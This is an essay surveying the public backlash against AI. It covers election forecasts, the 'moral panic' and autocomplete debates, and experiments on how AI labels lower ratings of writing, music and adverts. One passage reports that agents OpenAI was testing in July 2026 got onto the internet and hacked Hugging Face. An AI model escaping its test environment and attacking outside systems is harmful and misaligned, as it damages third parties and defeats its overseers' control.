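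In *The growing AI backlash*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he predicted about a year earlier that the backlash would be a major factor in the 2028 presidential election, and he thinks the prediction is on track. The causes he lists include damage to education, deepfake pornography, bias in hiring and unwanted data centres. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of that election. He admits that this will sound absurd to most Americans, since AI didn't appear on Gallup's latest list of voters' most important issues.

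McGuire argues that the capabilities of the best models double about every four months, so by the election they would be 250 times more capable than when he wrote, and job losses and other disruptions would have affected many voters personally. The arithmetic is correct, but he doesn't explain how much anger each doubling should produce. Still, his prediction could clearly fail, whereas Marcus's phrase "a major factor" is loose enough that he will probably be able to say he was right.

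### What the accounts imply beyond chat

None of these writers set out to forecast what happens when people use chatbots less. The table lists what they expect, or at least mention, for each of the three ways language models could move beyond chat.

| Account | Built-in AI | Agents | Decisions people don't see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krugman | More resentment, because people can't refuse it | Not discussed | Not discussed |
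| Amodei | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Persily | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Patel | More dislike as companies put AI everywhere | More dislike, because agents need access to personal records | Only automated arbitration, which he doubts |
| Watson | More resentment, because nobody agreed to it | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Brennan | More use that people didn't choose | Mentions helpline agents as hard to escape | Not discussed |
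| Marcus | Not discussed | Not discussed | Names biased hiring as a cause of backlash |
| Brookings | Not discussed | Not discussed | Regulation, once someone documents the abuse |
| *Artificial Debates* | Wider opposition, because everyone has a stake | Not discussed | Not discussed |

The rows for Amodei and Persily are empty because their explanations don't depend on the form AI takes. Amodei's explanation implies that distrust will continue until AI delivers large benefits, and Persily's implies that it will continue until people expect to gain from AI. Agents that replace office workers would presumably make fewer people expect to gain. An agent that saved people hours of form-filling might begin to reduce the distrust Amodei describes, although the benefits he has in mind are cures for diseases.

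Only Marcus and Brookings connect the backlash to biased decisions about people, and neither explains how the person affected would find out.

### Distrust without attention

A cause can persist while people stop thinking about it. Americans lost faith in technology companies well before 2022 but kept using Google and Facebook. Likewise, AI use keeps climbing even though more than three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, according to Fortune (2026). Kane could reply that people have no real alternative to using it, but that wouldn't explain how they vote. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, in one poll after the November midterms.

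Attention to AI also comes in bursts, which can end as quickly as they begin. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that a junior Anthropic employee's warning that AI could end humanity drew 142 million views on X in about a day and a half in September. Sun, who expects more conflict over AI, concedes that a worse disaster might give people something else to worry about.

Distrust makes it easier to revive an objection that people have stopped raising. If people would dismiss an advert about curing cancer, they would probably also dismiss a company's assurance that its hiring software is fair, and they would be receptive to a newspaper report that it was not. The causes in this section therefore seem to explain occasional outbursts of opposition better than constant pressure.

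Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* asks whether opposition to AI has become inseparable from the debate over wealth inequality. If it has, people might demand a tax on billionaires during an outburst. That tax might satisfy much of the public, and employers could go on using the same software to rank CVs.

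## The view that opposition is aimed at the wrong target

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact, and Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, argue that much of the backlash is misdirected, as a tax on billionaires would be if it were meant to fix biased hiring software. They share many of the protesters' complaints, including those about energy use, exploited workers and companies taking artists' work without permission. But they think people who protest against "AI" as if it were one thing end up helping the companies they mean to fight.

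### One word for many things

Luccioni and LaCroix start their argument with the word "AI", which can mean a statistical method, a particular model, an app, a field of research, the data centres, or a future superintelligence that may never exist. They distinguish three problems. *Referential indeterminacy* means that people use the word for different things and often switch between them without noticing. *Conceptual indeterminacy* means that there is no agreed test for what counts as AI. *Ontological indeterminacy* means that the systems may have nothing in common except a name they acquired through history and marketing.

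The word "AI" is vague, but calling a product AI still makes it sound clever and powerful before anyone has asked what it does. Luccioni and LaCroix think the word works like what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and judges, as "cruel" does.

One example Luccioni and LaCroix give is Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and said in a 2026 interview that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They reply that the programs that help climate scientists are mostly small predictive models, while the data centres are being built for LLMs, which use far more energy. Because both are called AI, people can use the good done by small models to excuse the emissions of large ones.

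Protesters can also be imprecise about what they oppose. Vandals in Montreal wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute. Posters at other protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use.

All this seems right, and it fits the polls, where a respondent who dislikes "AI" could mean almost anything by it. But Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that policies to govern "AI" will necessarily fail if the word has no unified meaning, which is too strong. Knives and nerve gas have little in common, and governments still regulate weapons. A law can define its own terms, or it can regulate a use regardless of the technology. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves cite Colorado's law on automated decisions as a good example of the second approach.

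### A panic that the industry helps to spread

The argument next borrows the idea of a *moral panic* from sociology. In a moral panic, a society treats some group or condition as a threat to its values, and the outrage far exceeds the actual harm. Stanley Cohen described the typical course of one in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a book about the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups. A small incident gets sensational press coverage. Politicians and other "moral entrepreneurs" condemn the people involved, who become "folk devils", and experts offer diagnoses. The authorities respond with new laws or policing, which often stay in place after the panic ends.

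Luccioni and LaCroix think the alarm about AI partly follows this course. But Cohen's moral entrepreneurs were outsiders attacking the folk devils, while some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who run or invest in the companies that build it. The folk devil is also now an imagined, all-powerful machine rather than a marginal group of people.

A company might frighten its own customers because a product that could end civilisation seems very powerful, and so worth a lot of money. The journalist Brian Merchant calls this "doom marketing". The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined a related term, "criti-hype", in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the firms selling it.

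Luccioni and LaCroix also draw on *Policing the Crisis* (1978), in which Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that in unstable times politicians and the press direct public frustration at a visible symptom. With AI, a dispute over who owns the data or who pays for the power grid becomes a technical problem of controlling a superintelligent machine, and the industry's own engineers then look like the natural people to solve it.

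The last link is *reification*, treating an abstraction as a thing that acts by itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Luccioni and LaCroix say that talk of "rogue" agents made a corporate security failure look like a quirk of the machine. If protesters also speak of AI as a single agent with a will of its own, they help excuse the company.

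The Hugging Face example is good, but the charge of panic applies to less of the backlash than the paper's title suggests. Luccioni and LaCroix describe data-centre moratoria, strikes and copyright lawsuits as direct reactions to material harms, so those can't also be a panic. The rest is mainly fear of extinction or loss of control, and calling that a panic assumes the danger is small, which is what the two sides disagree about.

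In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Phillips (2026) replies that many of the people raising the alarm have nothing to sell. They include independent academics, whistleblowers and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a systemic risk to banks. Phillips admits that the industry exaggerates, but argues that the risk is still real.

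It's also unclear whether protest helps the companies. Luccioni and LaCroix offer no evidence that investors or legislators think more highly of AI because people demonstrate against it. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that voters in the November midterms went against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, which suggests that opposition is not good advertising for it. The argument is stronger for warnings of extinction, since, as Luccioni and LaCroix reasonably say, expensive licensing rules could protect the big laboratories from smaller rivals. But alarm about runaway AI can also lead to proposals that seem unlikely to benefit OpenAI. Phillips reports that in September, soon after the news about OpenAI's agents, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research.

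Merchant seems undecided about whom the AI extinction story helps. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), he told readers not to expect extinction but thought the idea might help the movement against the technology companies. Twelve days later, in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), he wrote that the same story was putting Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to maximize their profits. Both could be true if people join the protests out of fear while the AI laboratories help write the rules.

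### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Luccioni and LaCroix also say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. This claim is about attention and doesn't depend on what "AI" means, so it could be wrong even if they are right about the word.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI's existential risk make people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. Different groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate risks, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content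 would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall, and in the first study it rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

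One result points the other way. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study, of 4,800 people, partly to check such results. It found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. So the drop in the second study was probably a fluke, though a small effect on this measure remains possible.

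The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people less concerned about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about attention over months and years, because participants could rate every danger a ten, while a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The participants also came from Prolific, a paid online panel, and gave their answers two years before the current wave of warnings.

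*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual people's thinking, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Phillips mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government agency, has moved from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. He takes this as a sign that the risks are serious. But the agency has a limited budget, and if it dropped its work on ethics to make the change, this is the displacement that Luccioni and LaCroix describe.

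Most other evidence counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judges the claim largely unsupported, partly because search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. That is suggestive at best, since interest might have grown faster without such talk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared press coverage with academic work on AI risk and found that journalists focus more on tangible harms such as misuse, misinformation and environmental damage. Politicians can also work on more than one issue. Earlier this year Sanders proposed a moratorium on data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, as Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports, and in September he turned to superintelligence.

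Talking about extinction may not have been a very good way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (November 2025), who work for organisations that study and run public campaigns, concluded that messages about it had failed to produce lasting mobilisation. Concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. The events of this autumn may have changed that, but it's too early to tell.

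### Critics who think AI is only autocomplete

Dan Kagan-Kans makes almost the opposite complaint in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026). He thinks America's left-wing intellectuals underrate AI because they have decided it is fake. He supports this with quotes from n+1, The Nation, The New Republic and The New York Review of Books, and from the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow, who mocked people on his blog Pluralistic (2025) for expecting their "spicy autocomplete machine" to wake up.

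The autocomplete view starts from the fact that an LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The view's best-known image dates from 2021, when the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called such models "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without knowing what the words refer to. Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

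Kagan-Kans replies that although the prediction is simple, a model may need something more complex to predict well. A model that can continue millions of different texts has probably had to build some representation of the world they describe. Companies also train their models further, by rewarding answers that people prefer and by teaching them to work through problems in steps, so "predicts the next word" may no longer be a full description. He compares the dismissal to an old argument against climate science, that carbon dioxide can't matter much because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That argument ignores how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

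He also notes that because Bender's argument is about what is possible "in principle," no improvement in the models could count against it. The argument is a philosophical position about meaning, but many people who repeat it think they are talking about what the software can do.

In autumn 2025, n+1 predicted that progress would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out. In his view, such mistakes do harm because people who are waiting for a bubble to burst have little reason to plan for job losses or to ask what a government could do with the technology.

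Kagan-Kans is less convincing when he finds it bizarre that critics say bosses are replacing workers with AI and also say that AI can't do the work. The two claims are compatible, because an employer can sack people in the false belief that AI can do their jobs. A historian commenting beneath the article raises a different objection, which gets stronger as the models improve. Humanities scholars mostly don't doubt that LLMs work, the historian writes, but they worry about students who get the calculator before they have learned to add.

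Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls, to successful campaigns against data centres, and to the 2023 strikes, in which American actors and screenwriters demanded limits on AI with public support. He also credits the left with California's No Robo Bosses Act, a bill about employers' use of automated decisions. He concedes that AI executives deserve some of the credit, because they have spent years saying they intend to automate the world's jobs.

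The two writers are partly arguing about different things. Kagan-Kans asks whether the critics understand the technology, while Merchant asks whether they are winning. Screenwriters can bargain over their contracts without a theory of meaning. Merchant doesn't rely on the autocomplete view either. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he said he wouldn't call AI useless and that it can write code. Still, a union that expects AI to fail may settle for weaker terms than one that expects it to improve. In *The Critics are Right*, the campaigner Catherine Bracy calls Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly sides with Kagan-Kans.

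Some opponents of AI overrate it and others underrate it. A protester who fears killer robots and an essayist who dismisses language models as autocomplete may march against the same data centre, and both might still oppose it if their beliefs about AI were corrected.

### How the doubts about AI's abilities have aged

Luccioni and LaCroix tend to underrate how useful AI is at work. They write that its time savings there "have yet to be quantified", and they cite a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR in which programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer with it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the trial had 16 experienced developers do 246 real tasks on software projects they already knew well.

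It was a careful study of the tools available between February and June 2025. METR's researchers started a larger one that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the measured benefit will be too small. Even so, developers who returned from the original trial now seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included no change. Luccioni and LaCroix published nine months after this update and cite only the original result.

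*The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which those using AI completed about 26% more tasks. But Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies and found that AI raised coding productivity more than software output. With agents, work piled up at code review. This supports Luccioni and LaCroix's narrower point that gains from one tool on one task don't show that "AI" improves work in general.

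Results in this field go out of date quickly. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes some 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

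Luccioni and LaCroix say the panic is about a fictional projection of commercial software. That description is harder to defend for models that speed up their own development and have broken into another company's systems, although none of this makes extinction likely. The view that these models are just autocomplete is even harder to defend.

### Aiming at systems that nobody can name

Most of this dispute doesn't matter to a rejected job applicant, because software can discriminate whether or not it understands anything. A crude scoring formula can do it as well as the best LLM.

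Luccioni and LaCroix want people to name the particular tool they object to. They also want governments to improve public knowledge of AI and apply existing negligence and consumer protection laws. Naming the tool is good advice for a journalist or a regulator, but an applicant who never hears about the software can't follow it. As companies put LLMs into more products, fewer people will be able to say exactly what they are objecting to.

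A vague distrust of AI may be useful here, because it makes people ready to object to hiring software as well as chatbots. That may be part of why most Americans in Gallup's poll rated AI worse than a person at recommending whom to hire, though few can have seen it used for this.

Legislators can't draft a law from a vague dislike of AI. A government could respond to a demand to stop AI by cancelling a data centre, and no employer would have to change anything. The No Robo Bosses Act had a better target because it dealt with decisions that employers make, and it didn't matter whether protesters thought the software only mimicked language or was superintelligent.

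## Whether dislike follows what people can see

The bleak forecast starts from the claims that people dislike the AI they can see (step 1) and that companies are moving AI to places where people can't see it (step 2). If step 1 is right, people should think less of a story, a song or a designer once they know AI was involved, and they should have little against AI they don't notice. Dozens of experiments have tested the first prediction. There is much less evidence on the second, and a lot of it comes from asking people to imagine AI being used without their knowledge.

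### The same story under two labels

In the usual experiment, everyone reads the same text, but the researchers tell a random half of the readers that AI wrote it and the other half that a person did. Any difference between the groups' ratings, apart from chance variation, then comes from the label.

A few months after ChatGPT came out, Raj, Berg and Seamans gave 1,383 Americans short pieces it had written about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart or the Mona Lisa (*Art-ificial Intelligence*, 2023). Readers scored the pieces from 1 to 7 for creativity, quality and enjoyment, and those who knew ChatGPT had written them gave much the same scores as those who thought "an author" had. But when 1,342 new readers scored poems about regret, memory and impermanence, those who knew ChatGPT had written the poem gave lower scores than those who credited "a poet". The gap was small, between 0.14 and 0.18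 of a standard deviation, and most of it came from poems in the first person. Raj and colleagues suggested that readers object when software writes as if it had human experiences, and that the objection might fade as people got used to such tools.

Both ideas did badly in later tests. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes sixteen experiments, with 27,491 participants, that the three researchers had run by June 2024. The researchers replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots, gave the AI a name and a gender, had participants read about how capable it was, and asked some of them to judge only coherence and logic. None of these changes reliably removed the penalty, and readers' familiarity with AI tools made no consistent difference. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing,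 Berg Research Finds* gives the average drop as 6.2%, so a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 gets about 4.7. The moon-landing experiment, in which the label had no effect, is not among the sixteen because half of its texts were non-fiction. Including it changes the average very little.

In one variation, readers liked even prize-winning stories by human writers less when they believed AI had written them, so they weren't just reacting to bland prose. Readers also marked a story down about as heavily when they believed that a person had written it with AI's help. This matters for AI beyond chat, because a novelist who lets the AI in her word processor draft a few paragraphs, and admits it, may be marked down about as much as if AI had written the whole book.

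The researchers favour authenticity as the explanation. Readers found the labelled stories less authentic, and the penalty disappeared once the analysis accounted for that. This is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because a reader who already dislikes a story may call it inauthentic for that reason.

The participants came from an online panel and were probably more at ease with technology than most people, and the last of them answered two and a half years ago. But a newer study, *Know Your Author* (2026), found that an AI label did not reliably change how Americans rated two short, uplifting stories, though it did affect how much effort they thought had gone into them. The penalty might be fading, but the experiment wasn't designed to detect an effect as small as 6%.

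*Know Your Author* found that readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the labelled stories, while readers who liked AI penalized them little or not at all. The label seems to work mainly by triggering a dislike that readers already have. If so, removing the label would prevent that reaction, but these readers would still dislike AI.

It is also unclear how much the lower ratings matter. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson had 654 people assess a short story and say how much money they would give up, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it as the others and offered as much money and work to finish it. A lower rating that doesn't change how people act is close to what the forecast means by a gesture.

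### Songs that listeners enjoy and won't recommend

Music makes it easier to separate disliking AI in principle from disliking what it produces. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked about music in general, 88% of people preferred music made by humans. That preference disappeared within sixty seconds of listening, and people rated an AI song as highly as when it was labelled "human-made".

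Listeners who enjoyed the AI song were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it by replaying it, exploring the artist or sharing it. Poe thinks this is because people like the songs but "don't want to be seen liking" them. This fits Josh May's view that anti-AI opinion is a social signal better than most of the other evidence does. The pair didn't find the same pattern with poetry, so it may not extend far beyond music.

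The economists Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement found in *Consumers prefer AI music until they're told it's AI* (2026) that knowing AI had made a song put German-speaking listeners off in some genres and not others. In their surveys in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, most people had nothing against AI music. In 2024 they played AI-made electronic dance music to listeners and told only some of them that AI had made it, which made no difference to the ratings. The next experiment used both pop and electronic songs, some by humans and some by AI. On average, listeners were more inclined to hear the AI songs again, but learning that AI had made them reduced both this inclination and the price listeners would pay. Most of the drop came from pop listeners. The dance-music study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, since the working paper, *When Music is Made by AI*, gives sample sizes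 of 2,000 for the surveys, 425 for the dance-music study and 1,248 for the last experiment. Another possible explanation is that people expect a pop song, but not a dance track, to have a person behind it.

Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* covers an experiment by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes that suggests why a label might matter. People who believe AI composed a piece may assume it lacks meaning, so they don't imagine a story to go with it and get less out of the same notes. A false label can spoil a human composer's work in the same way, and that harm doesn't depend on what AI can do.

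Meanwhile, dislike of AI music in principle has been growing. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that in consumer surveys by Luminate, an entertainment data company, net interest in the use of AI to make music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% that November. The decline was especially notable among young people. If Edelblum and Poe are right, many of the people who responded negatively would enjoy the songs. Both responses are valid, because a poll about "AI music" measures something different from a minute of listening.

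### People and products that admit to using AI

The disclosure effect also applies to people who use AI. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In each one, people trusted someone less after learning that person used AI at work. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had done some of the grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less if the designer disclosed it.

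Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked its output. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves, so a belief that the tools are useless is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers attribute the drop to legitimacy, meaning that people feel using AI isn't the proper way to do the job. If so, the penalty depends on a social norm, and norms about tools do change, as accountants' accepted use of spreadsheets shows. Evaluators who were well disposed towards technology and thought AI accurate penalised its use less, but they still penalised it.

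The best-known result on products dates from 2024, when Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University showed more than 1,000 American adults descriptions of goods and services with and without the words "artificial intelligence". According to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*, people were less inclined to buy when they saw the words, apparently because they felt less emotional trust in the product. The effect was stronger for products whose failure would be more serious. However, participants only stated their intentions about imaginary purchases, and companies have since put "AI" on so many products that people may no longer react to the label.

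Studies of advertising come closer to measuring behaviour. MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure*, a trade report, describes eight studies, some using data from Meta, in which telling people that AI had helped to make an advert cut the share who clicked on it by 2.23 percentage points. That would be a large drop for an ordinary online advert, which only a few people in a hundred click. People thought the adverts had taken little effort and assumed that the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advert promoted a brand's machine-driven efficiency. People seem to object less when they already expect AI from the product.

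*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people thought labelled content less accurate, but that the label had limited effects beyond this. The experiments together give strong evidence that disclosing AI use has an effect, at least in some places and for now, though one that is hard to call large. They support only half of step 1, because they show that people react when they see AI but can't show that people would be content with AI they don't see.

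### When people find out afterwards

If admitting to AI costs trust and sales, people and companies have a reason to keep quiet about it.

Not disclosing the use of AI works well at first. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Those who knew from the start that AI had written the message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. Those who didn't know suspected nothing, because the text was of professional quality. The lower retention is unlikely to be a show of disapproval, since people don't usually forget health advice on purpose.

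But when readers discovered afterwards that AI had been used, their trust in the source of the message dropped substantially, which didn't happen when the source had been open from the beginning. Schilke and Reimann similarly found that admitting to using AI reduced trust, and that being exposed by someone else reduced it more.

Some of that extra anger is probably about the concealment rather than the AI. A health agency might also lose trust if people learned that it had secretly paid a drug company's staff to write its leaflets. To separate the two causes, a study would have to compare hidden AI use with some other hidden shortcut. The distinction may not matter much for a forecast, because anyone who discovers that a company hid its use of AI will always discover the concealment too.

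This makes step 2 riskier for companies than the forecast implies. Hidden AI does seem to avoid opposition while it stays hidden, but the objection is dormant in the sense described earlier, and exposure can bring it back stronger. Friedrichsen and colleagues mention that in March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel from its catalogue over concerns that AI had helped to write it. However, the threat of exposure is weakest for the systems that do the most harm. Anyone can read a novel and look for tell-tale phrases, but a rejected job applicant has no text to examine.

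Labelling laws could keep AI use visible, but they have gaps. Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that under the European Union's AI Act, a musician can use AI for the lyrics or the backing without a label, provided that a human keeps final oversight of the whole process. The law distinguishes work made by AI from work made with it, but readers in the sixteen writing experiments did not, and penalised both. So the most common use of AI in creative work is likely to be one that needs no label, even though audiences would mark the work down if they knew.

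### AI in search, homes and feeds

AI summaries in search results are probably the built-in AI that the most Americans have seen. In Pew's February 2026 survey, the share of adults who read the summaries was 11 percentage points higher than the share who used chatbots. So at least 11% of adults read text from a language model without using a chatbot, or without thinking that they use one.

Gottfried and colleagues also found that about 35% of adults had a smart speaker at home, while smaller shares had a doorbell (18%), robot vacuum cleaner (13%) or thermostat (11%) with AI features. These figures somewhat weaken Nilay Patel's claim that ordinary people never took to the smart home. For the last three devices, the survey first asked whether people owned one and then whether it had AI features, so it counted only what owners *recognise* as AI. Someone whose doorbell distinguishes visitors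 from cats may well have said it had no AI features. The true figures could therefore be higher, and the uncounted owners would be the people described in step 2.

None of this shows that people approve, since a summary placed above the links is hard to avoid reading. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, yet a third of the country has a smart speaker.

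Friedman, a designer, argues in *No, People Don't Want More AI In Their Life* that people would be happier if AI were further in the background. He complains about bolt-on AI features that people didn't ask for, which interrupt their work and leave them with mistakes to find and correct. He thinks people want "AI-second" tools that do dull jobs reliably and unobtrusively, and that it doesn't much matter whether they are branded as AI. He gives no evidence of his own, and the article promotes his course on designing AI interfaces. But his view matches the prediction in step 1, and he is on the users' side. If he is right, part of the present irritation is about bad software, and better software will end that part without any deception.

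The argument about "AI slop" can be read as a test of whether dislike follows what people can see. The phrase means cheap, mass-produced AI content of the kind that fills social media feeds. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) collected 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted them by what people were saying. One post could fall into several categories.

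| What the posts and comments were about | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Visible faults, such as merged bodies or misspelt signs | 108 |
| Cruel or offensive content, such as animals in distress | 92 |
| Enjoyment of the content | 68 |
| Stories that make no sense | 63 |
| Feeds full of repetitive AI content | 43 |
| False or misleading claims | 39 |
| The mere fact that AI made it | 35 |
| Platforms that force it on users or ignore their settings | 30 |

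These are selected rows, and the sample is skewed because most people who post "AI slop" have already made up their minds. That makes it more surprising that so few of them objected to content just because AI made it. Three times as many pointed to faults they could see. Image and video models produce fewer of those faults every year, so the most common complaint is also the most likely to disappear. Complaints about cruelty won't disappear in the same way, because people choose to make videos of kittens in blenders, and better models will make those videos more realistic.

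Some people also enjoy AI videos. One, a melodrama about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a richer cat, had 186.5 million views. Some viewers who enjoyed such videos refused to call them slop, while others used the word affectionately. If people use "slop" only for AI content they dislike, hostility to slop could remain strong even as they watch more AI video.

Users who wanted less of it had trouble avoiding it. They described pressing "not interested" hundreds of times and erasing a decade of viewing history, but said the videos came back. Some wrote about cancelling subscriptions or going back to cable television. Li and Banks relied on what people said on Reddit, so they can't tell how many followed through.

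Companies have responded differently. Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" AI tracks amid complaints from artists and users. Pinterest introduced tools for filtering out AI content, which is close to an off switch, and the head of YouTube made "managing AI slop" a priority for 2026. A Meta executive, by contrast, said he expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms much as human ones do. The first three companies conceded something to people's complaints without giving up AI, although Spotify also has a financial reason to remove spam, which takes a share of the royalties. Filters and clean-ups deal with obviously artificial content, and they may leave the AI that people don't notice in a better position than before.

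Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported that its AI customer service assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in February 2024, which it estimated was the work of about 700 human agents. According to Dejan AI, the company began hiring people again in May 2025, and its chief executive said that it had given too much weight to cost and that service quality had fallen. Klarna later called the hiring a pilot and said it would continue to invest in AI. It seems to have been responding to poor service more than to opposition to AI, so a better assistant might well face no resistance.

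### From chatbots to decisions about people

Step 1 also implies that dislike of visible AI doesn't spread to less visible uses. If people who are annoyed by chatbots become warier of software that assesses loans, companies that move AI out of the chat window will avoid less of the backlash than they might hope.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman et al., 2025) reports two Swiss surveys that asked the same questions, one of 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and one of a new sample of 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Both described seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview from their CVs, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. People said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide, and how much control humans should have.

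The survey described AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions, and asked people to disregard the robots in films. Its examples included Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but not chatbots in either year. The questions were about the kind of AI that people rarely see operating.

| Average over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
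| Not at all acceptable for AI to decide | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human should decide, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI should decide, with a human checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI should decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

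The two kinds of "unacceptable" together rose from 47% to 52%, so the change is mostly that people object more strongly, with more now ruling AI out completely. Acceptance fell significantly for at least four of the seven decisions. Hiring was among the least acceptable uses both times, along with ending therapies and releasing prisoners.

This is good evidence that the mood about generative AI reached systems that have nothing to do with chat. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause, because other things happened in the seventeen months between the surveys, and the researchers didn't question the same people twice. But the timing matches the jump in American concern between 2022 and 2023, and opinion moved in the opposite direction from what one would expect if people had simply been getting used to AI.

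Acceptance fell among people without university degrees but stayed fairly steady among graduates. It fell significantly among women for five of the seven decisions, and among men only for loans. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT but only 45% had tried it, and the share of Swiss news articles that mention AI had grown steeply. If unpleasant experiences with chatbots had caused the change, it would probably be strongest among the people most likely to use them, and in most countries graduates use them more than other people do. News and conversation seem a likelier cause, though Baumann and colleagues didn't test this.

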